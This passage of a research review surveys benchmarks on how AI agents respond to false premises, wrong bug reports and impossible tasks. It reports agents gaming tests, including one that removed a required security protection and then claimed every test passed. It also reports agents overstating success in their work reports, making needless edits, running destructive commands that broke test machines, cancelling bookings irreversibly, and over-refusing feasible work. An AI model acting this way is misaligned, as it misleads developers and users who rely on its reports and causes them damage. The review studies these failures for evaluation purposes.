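In Wang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash could usually name and explain the error in a cancer question when it had to look for one. But noticing an error does not guarantee a correct explanation. The models that Chen and colleagues trained on the drug letters sometimes refused without giving the right reason.

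Neither result shows whether the reply served the user's goal. Sambara and colleagues came closer by checking whether models held back the answer that physicians thought unwise to give. GPT-5 often gave that answer even after correcting the patient. But the physicians did more than hold it back, since they also gave the patient something better. Ruan and colleagues judged the solutions themselves, and their more successful prompt told models to work out the user's beliefs first, roughly as Pollack had recommended.

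These tests measure different parts of a correction, on different questions, so their scores cannot show how often a model gets the whole correction right. Wang and colleagues' scale also gives no credit for recognising why the user was mistaken. A reply to the woman with advanced lymphoma could earn full marks by saying only "That's false, because advanced lymphoma is treatable". A reply that followed McCoy's approach would add that some other advanced cancers are much harder to treat, which may be what her companions had in mind. To serve her goal, it would also help her tell her child what treatment might involve.

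## Coding agents given a wrong bug report

A language model asked about Newton's third law can only check the question's premise against what it has learned or read. A coding agent is a language model that can also open and edit files and run commands, so it can often test a premise directly. If a developer asks it to fix the bug that logs users out when they change their password, the agent can change a password and see what happens. A test that takes a few seconds and interrupts nobody is nearly always worth running.

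A coding agent's mistakes also last longer than a wrong answer in a conversation, because when it "fixes" working code, it leaves changed files that other people have to review and maintain.

### Bugs that are already fixed

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents edit code that needs no change. Its benchmark, FixedBench, uses 200 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects, each with the developers' own fix and tests to check it. The researchers applied the fix first, then gave the agent the old bug report. The agent should therefore have left the code unchanged, though it could add tests and edit comments or documentation without penalty.

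The project was ready to run, and the latest entry in its change history was the fix. Even so, the five models (Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B) made unneeded edits in 35% to 65% of cases.

The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows how often each correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
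|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that there is nothing to fix | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Asking the agents to reproduce the bug made no real difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Both improved only when the instruction also said that "nothing to fix" was an acceptable outcome. This fuller instruction still helped when the researchers removed the change history and left the agents to set up the project themselves. Under those conditions, Sonnet left the code alone in 50.0% of cases when given only the bug report and in 72.9% when also given the fuller instruction. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 52.5% to 85.0%.

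Agents that investigated first did better. When Sonnet was given only the bug report, it had checked the change history in 64% of the runs where it left the code unchanged, compared with 31% of the runs where it made unneeded edits. When told only to reproduce and fix the bug, Sonnet identified it as already fixed in 79.5% of runs but left the code unchanged in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of runs it edited the code despite identifying the bug as fixed. That figure is rough, because another model labelled the runs and its labels did not always match a person's. This resembles GPT-5 correcting a patient's assumption and then answering the original question.

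Gloaguen and colleagues call this tendency to act when no action is needed "action bias". They attribute it to training, in which models mostly practise on tasks that require a change and so learn to equate success with producing a patch. They did not test this explanation by training a model differently, but it would explain why permission to do nothing helped so much.

Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort helped little. The model left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort, a difference well within the margin of error. In the main experiment, which also used extra-high effort, the figure was 60.5%, so two measurements at the same setting differed by more than the apparent gain from longer reasoning.

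### Bugs that are only half fixed

An agent allowed to stop may stop too early. To test this, the researchers took 150 bugs that a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had failed to fix, and left its faulty patches in place. The right response was now to change the code.

| Model and instruction | Wrongly left the code alone | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report alone | 70.7% | 8.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, with "nothing to fix" as an option | 81.3% | 6.0% |
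| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report alone | 77.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with "nothing to fix" as an option | 93.6% | 2.9% |

The faulty patch caused most of the drop in the fix rate. Without it, Sonnet fixed 27.3% of the same bugs and GPT-5.4 mini fixed 24.4%. Both models seem to have treated an existing patch as a sign that the bug was already fixed.

The fuller instruction made this worse, but it prevented far more needless edits than fixes. Sonnet's success rate rose 15.5 points on fully fixed bugs and fell 2.7 points on half-fixed ones. If the two kinds of success mattered equally, the instruction would do more harm than good only if half-fixed bugs were about six times as common as fully fixed ones. For GPT-5.4 mini, the ratio is about twelve. The instruction also did not reduce either model's success on bugs that nobody had touched. But the two errors may not be equally serious. A reviewer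 can see a needless edit, whereas a live bug can go unnoticed if an agent wrongly closes the report, much as someone can give up a true belief after a false alarm in question answering.

### A plausible but wrong diagnosis

Many bug reports describe a real problem and then guess wrongly at its cause. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function meant to compute an accuracy score for the categories a user selects. A user reported that it averaged over all the categories whenever the selection included category 0. In fact, it ignored the selection every time. The agent followed the report and wrote a special rule for category 0, which left the real bug in place.

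To test this, the researchers chose bugs that at least three of five models had already solved. They gave a language model the correct fix and had it write two or three sentences blaming something else nearby. An agent worked on the bug with this false explanation attached, and the researchers stopped its run once it had gathered enough information to act. They then gave the record of that run to each model under test and asked for the next step. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether that step accepted the false explanation, showed some doubt about it or resisted it.

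MIRAGE-Bench applies the same method to six "risk settings", one of which has two versions. The table shows how often two of the models clearly acted on something that the record contradicted or did not support.

| Setting | Example | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty instructions | The report blames the wrong code. | 34.8% | 20.3% |
| Unachievable goal | The agent must sort a list by a column that does not exist. | 59.3% | 45.7% |
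| Question beyond the agent's knowledge | A colleague asks how long an inspection will last. | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Action without effect | A click fails to open the right person's chat. | 38.5% | 20.5% |
| Repetitive history | The agent has tried the same thing several times. | 34.5% | 32.5% |
| History with an error | A test still fails after the agent's fix. | 31.1% | 18.5% |
| Pop-up | An advertisement or survey appears. | 0.0% | 15.0% |

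Every model did worse on unachievable goals than on false diagnoses. In one case, GPT-4o was told to sort incidents by "Company eye", a column that did not exist. It selected the "Company" column instead of reporting that the task was infeasible. Computer-use agents often face this kind of task.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. The judge also agreed with human labels only about 76% of the time. More fundamentally, the evaluation stops after one step, whereas a coding agent that starts in the wrong place can still run the tests, see them fail and change its approach.

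### What happens when the agent can finish the job

In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents work on each task to the end. For SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, a model that knew the correct fix explored the project and wrote a wrong suggestion about which file to edit, what to change or what had caused the bug. The suggestion sounded confident and began with "I think". Tasks from Terminal-Bench, which are done on the command line, came with similar advice about settings, causes and commands. The agents were free to ignore the advice. The table shows the share of tasks they completed without and with it.

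| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% → 68.8% | 53.8% → 37.2% | 67.4% → 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% → 70.8% | 53.8% → 42.8% | 68.5% → 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% → 71.4% | 61.5% → 63.0% | 67.4% → 53.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% → 75.5% | 71.0% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 61.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% → 64.0% | 57.5% → 48.0% | 76.5% → 58.0% |

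Bad advice lowered the score in all but one of these comparisons. Wu and colleagues also found that models failed 13% to 29% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with it that they had each solved without it. Some of these failures are due to chance, since an agent may not solve the same task twice. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed 6.5% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it had solved without the advice, even though its overall score went up.

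Being able to run the code protects agents to some extent. When the researchers ordered them to follow the wrong suggestion, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 50.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash 60.6%. The researchers credit the tests, which let the agents correct themselves.

A general warning that users may ask for the wrong thing was less reliable. On Terminal-Bench it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 36.0% to 55.1%, but on SWE-bench Verified it made almost no difference (68.8% without the warning and 68.6% with it). Telling the agent which suggestion to ignore restored its normal score on SWE-bench Verified, but writing that warning requires already knowing which suggestion is wrong.

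When agents followed the advice, they seldom wrote that they were deferring to the user. In 54% to 89% of these cases, depending on the model, they treated the suggestion as a fact, which looks more like accommodation than obedience. In failed runs, this usually happened early.

A true report can also mislead an agent by what it emphasises. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) describes a bug in ZooKeeper, a program that helps groups of servers coordinate. The bug report focused on how the servers reach a majority, or quorum, so agents often limited their search to a folder called "quorum". The cause was in a file outside that folder, so their keyword searches missed it. Agents working on such systems often cannot quickly test a diagnosis, which removes their main advantage over a model that only answers questions.

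Agents can't solve the problem of wrong bug reports by ignoring what users tell them. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 2.9% of bugs when it had to find them itself. On a subset of the projects, it fixed 75.3% when it also had information from the original reports.

### Complaints about code that works

Sometimes an agent finishes writing working code and the user then says it is wrong. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) tested this with simulated users whose complaints named no failing case. Four Gemini models made unneeded edits after 56% to 80% of the mistaken complaints. Few of these edits broke the feature the user had complained about, but they wasted work and put other code at risk.

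Bui's remedy was to have the agent write down what it had checked, and how sure it was, before it read the user's reply. If the complaint was vague and the agent had good evidence that the code worked, it asked which case had failed. Unneeded edits fell to between 23% and 50%. In a separate test on reports and calculations, agents that wrote the record after reading the complaint gained less than a quarter as much as those that wrote it before, apparently because they adjusted the record to agree with the user.

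Simply telling an agent to stand firm worked badly. When the user reported real bugs in unfinished code, one model with such a rule left more than half of them alone. With the written record, it tried to fix all 11, though that is a small sample.

### Instructions that contradict each other

A task can also rest on the false belief that its description and tests agree. If the description says that a function should reject empty names and a test requires it to accept them, no patch can satisfy both. The agent should report the conflict, but Biyani and Dvijotham note in *SpecGuard* (2026) that agents rarely do. They tend to edit the test or write code that produces the expected output for that test alone. In one case, an agent removed a security protection that the task required it to keep, then reported that every test passed.

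Running the code doesn't reveal this kind of mistake, because a passing test is what misleads the agent. Reading the task beforehand is not enough either. A model that Biyani and Dvijotham asked to look for conflicts between the description and the tests missed 39.8% of them. Their own system translates the description and the tests separately into formal logic and checks whether any program could satisfy both. It missed far fewer conflicts but raised slightly more false alarms.

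### Working through a report that names the wrong file

Suppose a developer reports that invoices charge 20% tax instead of 22%, and asks an agent to correct the rate in invoice.py. That file contains an unused line, left over from an old version, that sets the rate to 20%. The program reads the rate from settings.toml.

| Step | Result | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create a test invoice for £100. | The total is £120. | The problem is real. |
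| 2. Write a test that expects £122. | The test fails. | The test can show whether a change works. |
| 3. Change the rate in invoice.py. | The test still fails. | That line does not control the tax. |
| 4. Undo the change and trace where the total gets its rate. | The program reads settings.toml. | The report probably names the wrong file. |
| 5. Change the rate in settings.toml. | The test passes. | This file controls the tax. |
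| 6. Search for anything else that reads the setting, and run all the tests. | Only the invoice program reads it, and every test passes. | The change is unlikely to break anything else. |

If the invoice in step 1 had come to £122, the agent should have stopped and reported that the bug was already fixed. An agent that skipped step 2 could have changed the line in invoice.py, run the existing tests and seen them all pass, because nothing depends on that line. It would then have reported success even though the tax was still wrong.

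The finished patch changes one line in settings.toml, adds one test, and leaves invoice.py as it was. The agent might report: "Invoices now charge 22%. The rate comes from settings.toml, so I changed it there. Nothing uses the rate in invoice.py. Shall I remove it?" If step 6 had shown that a refund program also used the setting and might need the old rate, the agent should have asked before keeping the change.

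The agent should run these steps even when the code seems to settle the question, because its own reading may be wrong. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims that four open models made in their reasoning while working on SWE-bench Pro. At least 13.5% of the claims about existing code were wrong, compared with 5.5% of claims about what the task required. The researchers traced two-thirds of the incorrect patches to false claims. When they corrected such a claim just before the agent submitted its work, the agent fixed the resulting defect 89% of the time.

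The agent's message to the developer can also be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the inaccurate claims in agents' reports overstated how far the task had succeeded. One agent reported "All clean" after a check, although the surviving output showed only that the check had run. The agent with the invoice bug should therefore include the new test's results from before and after the change, so that the developer can confirm the fix without relying on the agent's claim.

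## Booking, browsing and robot agents given impossible tasks

A coding agent can often find out whether a bug exists by running a test. An agent that books travel, operates a desktop or moves a robot arm usually has weaker evidence. If a search finds no 9:15 train, the railway may have withdrawn it, the train may be full, or the agent may have entered the wrong date. These agents also act outside their own workspace, where some mistakes are hard to undo.

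### One booking request, step by step

Suppose a traveller tells an agent, "Book me a seat on Friday's 9:15 direct to the coast." The railway withdrew the train last month.

| Step | What should happen | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the request. | The agent notes the day, the time, the destination and the word "direct". | Nothing looks wrong yet. |
| 2. Search for the train. | The booking site finds no match, so the agent looks for the reason. | The agent stops and reports "No seats on the 9:15." |
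| 3. List Friday's trains. | The agent finds an 8:50 with a change and a direct 10:05, but no 9:15. | It keeps looking for the 9:15 under other dates and station names. |
| 4. Report back. | The agent says that the timetable has no 9:15 and offers the other two trains. | It buys a seat on the 8:50 without asking, or reports a booking on the 9:15 that it never made. |
| 5. Book. | The traveller chooses a train and the agent buys the ticket. | |

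Step 3 gives the agent a good reason to stop searching. One failed search for the 9:15 proves little, but a full list of Friday's trains without it is strong evidence that it doesn't run that day, and further searches are unlikely to find it.

Simple rules can prevent some of these errors. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer service agents, includes a policy for an airline's booking agent. The agent must list the details of a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it, so it may not buy the 8:50 without asking. It may only provide information that came from the customer or its tools, so it may not invent a booking. If it can't handle a request, it must transfer the customer to a person. But the policy also forbids subjective recommendations, so the agent could list the 8:50 but perhaps not say that it looks like the best replacement.

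### Computer-use agents that carry on regardless

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. They use the term "blind goal-directedness" for a tendency to pursue a user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks, 30 of which have contradictory or infeasible goals.

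In one of these tasks, the user asks for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago. YouTube opened in 2005, so no such video exists, but agents kept scrolling. In another, the user asks for an image to be cropped to −400 by −500 pixels. Some agents opened the image editor, loaded the picture and selected the crop tool before noticing that the size was impossible, and some then tried other ways to do it.

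An agent that keeps trying to complete an impossible task can do damage. When agents failed to create a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition (disk space that a computer uses as extra memory) through the desktop menus, they tried powerful terminal commands instead, which sometimes left the test computer unable to start.

An agent can carry out some of the contradictory tasks, which makes them more dangerous. One user wants to protect confidential files by setting their permissions to 777, which lets every user of the computer read and change them. Like the traveller who takes the 10:05 to catch the noon ferry, this user is wrong about what the action will achieve. An agent that complies literally exposes the files, whereas an informed user would ask for tighter permissions.

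Across nine models, agents showed blind goal-directedness in 87.4% of the contradictory or infeasible tasks, compared with 80.8% of all 90 tasks. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate in this category at 70.0%, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest at 96.6%. The agents fully carried out the undesired action in only 28.9% of these tasks, largely because nearly half of the tasks were impossible. Prompts that told agents to consider feasibility and safety, or to reflect before each action, reduced this behavior, but much of it remained.

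Shayegani and colleagues noticed that agents often focused on how to do a task without considering whether to do it. Some also justified a doubtful action just by saying that the user had requested it.

The rates do not show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. They also included no tasks that could be done as asked, so an agent that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

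### Removing the tools a task needs

A request normally presupposes that the hearer can carry it out. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made this presupposition false by taking tools away from agents. They had three models solve tasks from existing benchmarks and recorded which tools each model used. They classed a tool as critical if it appeared in every successful run, then removed all the critical tools.

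Suppose three agents book the same train. All three use the timetable search and the payment tool, but only two use the fare calculator. The method removes the search and the payment tool and leaves the calculator. An agent tested this way still gets a request that looks routine, but can't complete it.

This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible with the remaining tools. The researchers instructed each model to judge before starting whether a task was feasible, and to output a stop signal if it wasn't. Continuing with an infeasible task counted as a false continuation.

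| Model | Original tasks completed | False continuations | False continuations on retail and airline tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 97.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most original tasks but continued on more than half of the infeasible ones. GPT-5.5 completed fewer original tasks but was much better at stopping on infeasible ones. For most models, the retail and airline tasks were the hardest to recognise as infeasible, perhaps because they involve long conversations and many dependent steps.

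Runs in which an agent failed to stop also used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as runs in which it stopped correctly. The researchers read 100 cases in which an agent had produced an answer without the critical tools. In 91 of them, it had not called any required tool. They suspect that the models had seen the answers in training, since the tasks came from public benchmarks. An agent would have no answer to remember for a traveller's booking, so if it behaved this way it would have to make one up.

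Having one model plan the task and another carry it out helped a great deal. The best pair continued on only 2.6% of infeasible tasks, probably because listing the steps in advance shows which tools are missing. However, a pair that stopped at every task would score 0%, so the figure has to be read together with performance on feasible tasks.

### Blockers found midway

An agent can see some obstacles before it does anything, such as a negative image size in the request or the lack of a payment tool in its list of tools. Others appear only after it has started, such as a full flight.

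*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these situations using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one version and hold back on the other, which differs by a single change to the request, the tools or the environment. The reason to hold back is visible at the start in 166 pairs, and the agent has to discover it in the other 97. These reasons include missing details and high stakes as well as infeasibility.

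An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%.

The researchers describe a traveller who asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some agents cancelled first, then found that no suitable seat was available. They reported the problem honestly, but the traveller now had no flight. The agents could discover the lack of seats only by using their tools, but they could have done so by searching before they cancelled.

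An agent can't always check first. In a similar task in *GRADUS* (2026), the customer asks for a replacement only after the agent has cancelled the original trip, and the flight they want doesn't have enough seats. Before cancelling, the agent could only have asked whether the customer still needed to travel.

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, separated recognising a blocker from acting on it. In one kind of task, a user asks the agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the blocker in 54 of 64 command-line tasks (84.4%), but it also formally abandoned the task for the right reason, without making up a result, in only 26 (40.6%). GPT-5 showed the same gap when it corrected patients and then answered their original questions anyway.

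The researchers then let a program improve the agent's "harness", meaning the prompts and control code around the model, without retraining the model. They tried two goals. One rewarded only correct abandonment of blocked tasks, and the other also rewarded solving feasible ones. On new retail tasks, the results were:

| Harness | Blocked tasks handled correctly | Feasible tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
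| Original | 8 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Improved for abandonment only | 8 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
| Improved for both | 10 of 32 | 19 of 32 |

Rewarding abandonment alone halved the number of feasible tasks solved and did not improve results on new blocked ones. The agent did not formally abandon any of the 32 feasible tasks, so it must have become worse at them in some other way. A benchmark that counted only needless refusals would have missed this decline. Each result comes from a single run per task, so the difference between 8 and 10 may be due to chance.

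Blockers that appeared midway remained the hardest. In retail, the harness improved for both goals handled 24% of them, compared with 67% to 68% of those visible earlier. These figures are for the tasks used for the improvement, and they use a looser standard that did not require the right reason. On the new retail tasks, all three harnesses failed on all 11 midway blockers.

### What searching does to a mistaken question

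An agent that can search may discover that a premise is false, but it may also collect material that makes a bad answer look well supported. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. On questions with false premises, the share of replies that correctly withheld an answer fell from 69.6% without search to 60.7% with it.

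One small model, Hermes 3 3B, accounts for more than half of that fall, dropping from 83.4% to 33.7%. Without it, the average fell by about four points, and two models did slightly better with search. Search also raised accuracy on similar but sound questions from 50.8% to 65.3%. For most of these models, search therefore helped on sound questions much more than it hurt on those with false premises.

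Over-searching means continuing to search after it has stopped improving the results. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while its ability to withhold an answer kept getting worse. They measured the waste as the cost per correct response:

cost per correct response = Σ(*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*) / number of correct responses

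*g* is the number of tokens the model generates for a question, *x* is the number it reads and *s* is the number of searches. The sum covers all the questions, and a correctly withheld answer counts as correct. The cost was 176 for GPT-4o mini without search and about 38,900 for a version of o4-mini built for long research tasks.

Models were better at withholding an answer when the search results directly contradicted the premise. But a search about tiger eggs may return many pages about tigers and eggs, and none that say tigers don't lay eggs.

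False premises are harder to notice inside questions that take several steps to answer. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, a study by a different team, wrote 889 unanswerable questions of this kind, 486 of them with false premises. They placed the flaw at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the chain of reasoning. With the tiger eggs, the three positions might look like this:

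| Position of the false premise | Question |
|---|---|
| Beginning | Which museum displays the eggs that tigers lay? |
| Middle | Which museum displays the eggs that India's national animal lays? |
| End | How many eggs does India's national animal lay? |

In the middle version, the model has to work out that the animal is a tiger, then stop instead of looking for the museum. The best of ten models, Qwen3.5-397B, responded correctly to 42.9% of all the questions when it could search. It scored 55.4% when the flaw came at the end, but only about 30% when the flaw came earlier and the question still had steps left to follow.

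Models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 answered 72.7% of the questions as if they were sound and almost never used up its eight searches. Qwen3.6-27B answered only 26.1% that way but ran out of searches on 54.8%. The booking agent could make the same two errors, inventing a result or searching without end. A model that rarely invents answers can therefore still fail by searching until it reaches the limit.

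Nine of the ten models did worse with search. Depending on the model, search turned 20% to 67% of correct refusals into errors and 4% to 17% of errors into correct refusals. When models declined to answer, they usually gave the right reason. Many runs kept searching after the model had found enough evidence to stop.

The researchers did not tell the models that they could decline, and they turned off extended reasoning, so other settings might produce better results. About one in ten questions in a sample failed the researchers' quality check. The benchmark also contains no sound questions, so it can't measure whether a model that declines more often also wrongly declines more sound questions.

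### Robots told to use something that isn't there

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. These models may behave much the same whether or not the instruction makes sense. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene and told the robot to pick it up. The robot reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and grasped the air. With the bottle back in place, the robot picked it up even when the instruction was "xxx".

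In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight such models on instructions that contradicted themselves, named absent objects, described false positions or asked for physically impossible actions. When the instruction named an absent object, the robots still completed the original task 64.3% of the time on average, compared with about 90% for sound instructions. The response to "xxx" suggests that a robot may simply be repeating a familiar movement, although someone watching might think it was deliberately substituting the nearest suitable object.

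When an instruction described a false position or landmark, the average fell to 51%. But a robot that fails a task has not necessarily rejected the instruction. The model OpenVLA completed the original goal in only 22.5% of all the tasks with mistaken instructions, yet on average it still moved about three-quarters as far towards the target as it did when the instruction was sound. The researchers call this "failed persistence".

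Adding a prompt to check the premises did not reliably help, and it mostly made two models, OpenVLA and π₀-FAST, worse overall. OpenVLA's completion of mistaken tasks fell by 5.4 percentage points, and its success on sound tasks fell by 20.2 points. For π₀-FAST, the drops were 20.8 and 38.8 points.

Training can work better. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model, *IVA*, on pairs of sound and mistaken instructions so that it could object in words and suggest an alternative. The project page reports that, on nine simulated tasks, IVA detected 100% of plausible requests for absent objects and 97.78% of absurd ones, such as "open the top elephant". It succeeded on 42.67% of sound instructions, compared with 38.67% for the baseline model.

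The training therefore did not measurably reduce performance on sound instructions. But the margins of error were more than eight points for each model, so a modest drop is still possible. The test also used the same nine tasks as the training, and both models completed fewer than half of the sound instructions.

A robot that moves between rooms also has to cope with not seeing everything at once. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people misremembered where an object was about one time in seven. Someone might send a robot to the kitchen for a plate that is in the lounge. The robot has to reach the kitchen and search it properly before it reports that the plate isn't there.

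The researchers paired each mistaken instruction with a sound one. An existing navigation model with an added "not found" option reached the right room and made the right decision in 33.8% of cases. Their system, ROAM, which uses one model to find the room and another to search it, did so in 37.6% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 41.4% with GPT-4o. Their main score also reflects how much of the room the robot saw and whether its search was too short or too long. On this score, the GPT-4o version did slightly worse than the GPT-3.5 version because it wandered for longer.

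ROAM sometimes reported that an object was missing when it was there. In 55.7% of these false alarms, the robot had failed to reach the right room, so it had looked for the object in the wrong place.

### What the benchmarks reward

To help a mistaken traveller, an agent has to do more than stop. The benchmarks mostly measure whether it stops.

| Researchers | Tasks | What counts as success on a bad request | Are there sound tasks too? |
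|---|---|---|---|
| Shayegani and colleagues | Desktop computer | Not pursuing the goal blindly | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Missing tools | A stop signal | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Bookings, files and other services | A refusal or clarifying question, without the harmful action | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Command line and retail | Formal abandonment for the right reason | Yes |
| Xie, Sun and colleagues | Multi-step questions | A refusal, question or correction that identifies the flaw | No |
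| Su and colleagues | Navigation | "Not found" after reaching the room | Yes |
| *IVA* | Robot arm | A refusal or clarification | Yes |

In most of these tests, an agent that says "There is no 9:15, but the 8:50 arrives before noon if you don't mind a change" gets no more credit than one that says only "There is no 9:15," and it can get less. Cheng and colleagues found that the largest Qwen model continued more often with reasoning turned on, partly because it suggested outside services the user could try when it should have given the stop signal. They call such replies over-helpful, but the user may well prefer them if the suggested services exist and would do the job.

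*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a classification of faulty instructions to robots, likewise treats abstaining as the correct response whenever an instruction presupposes something the scene contradicts. This rule is safe for a robot that cannot talk to anyone, but it leaves a person who asked for the wrong cup without any cup. Hsieh and colleagues trained their model to suggest alternatives, but the detection score records only whether the model accepted the instruction or objected, so a poor suggestion counts as much as a good one. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their system stops, and they leave asking for clarification or looking elsewhere to future work.

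Refusals are easier to score than suggested alternatives because researchers need to know only that the request is impossible. To score an alternative, they also need to know what the user was trying to achieve. They could give a simulated traveller a hidden goal, such as arriving by noon without changing trains, and let the agent ask questions and make offers. The agent would get credit for finding a train that suited the traveller, or for saying that none did.
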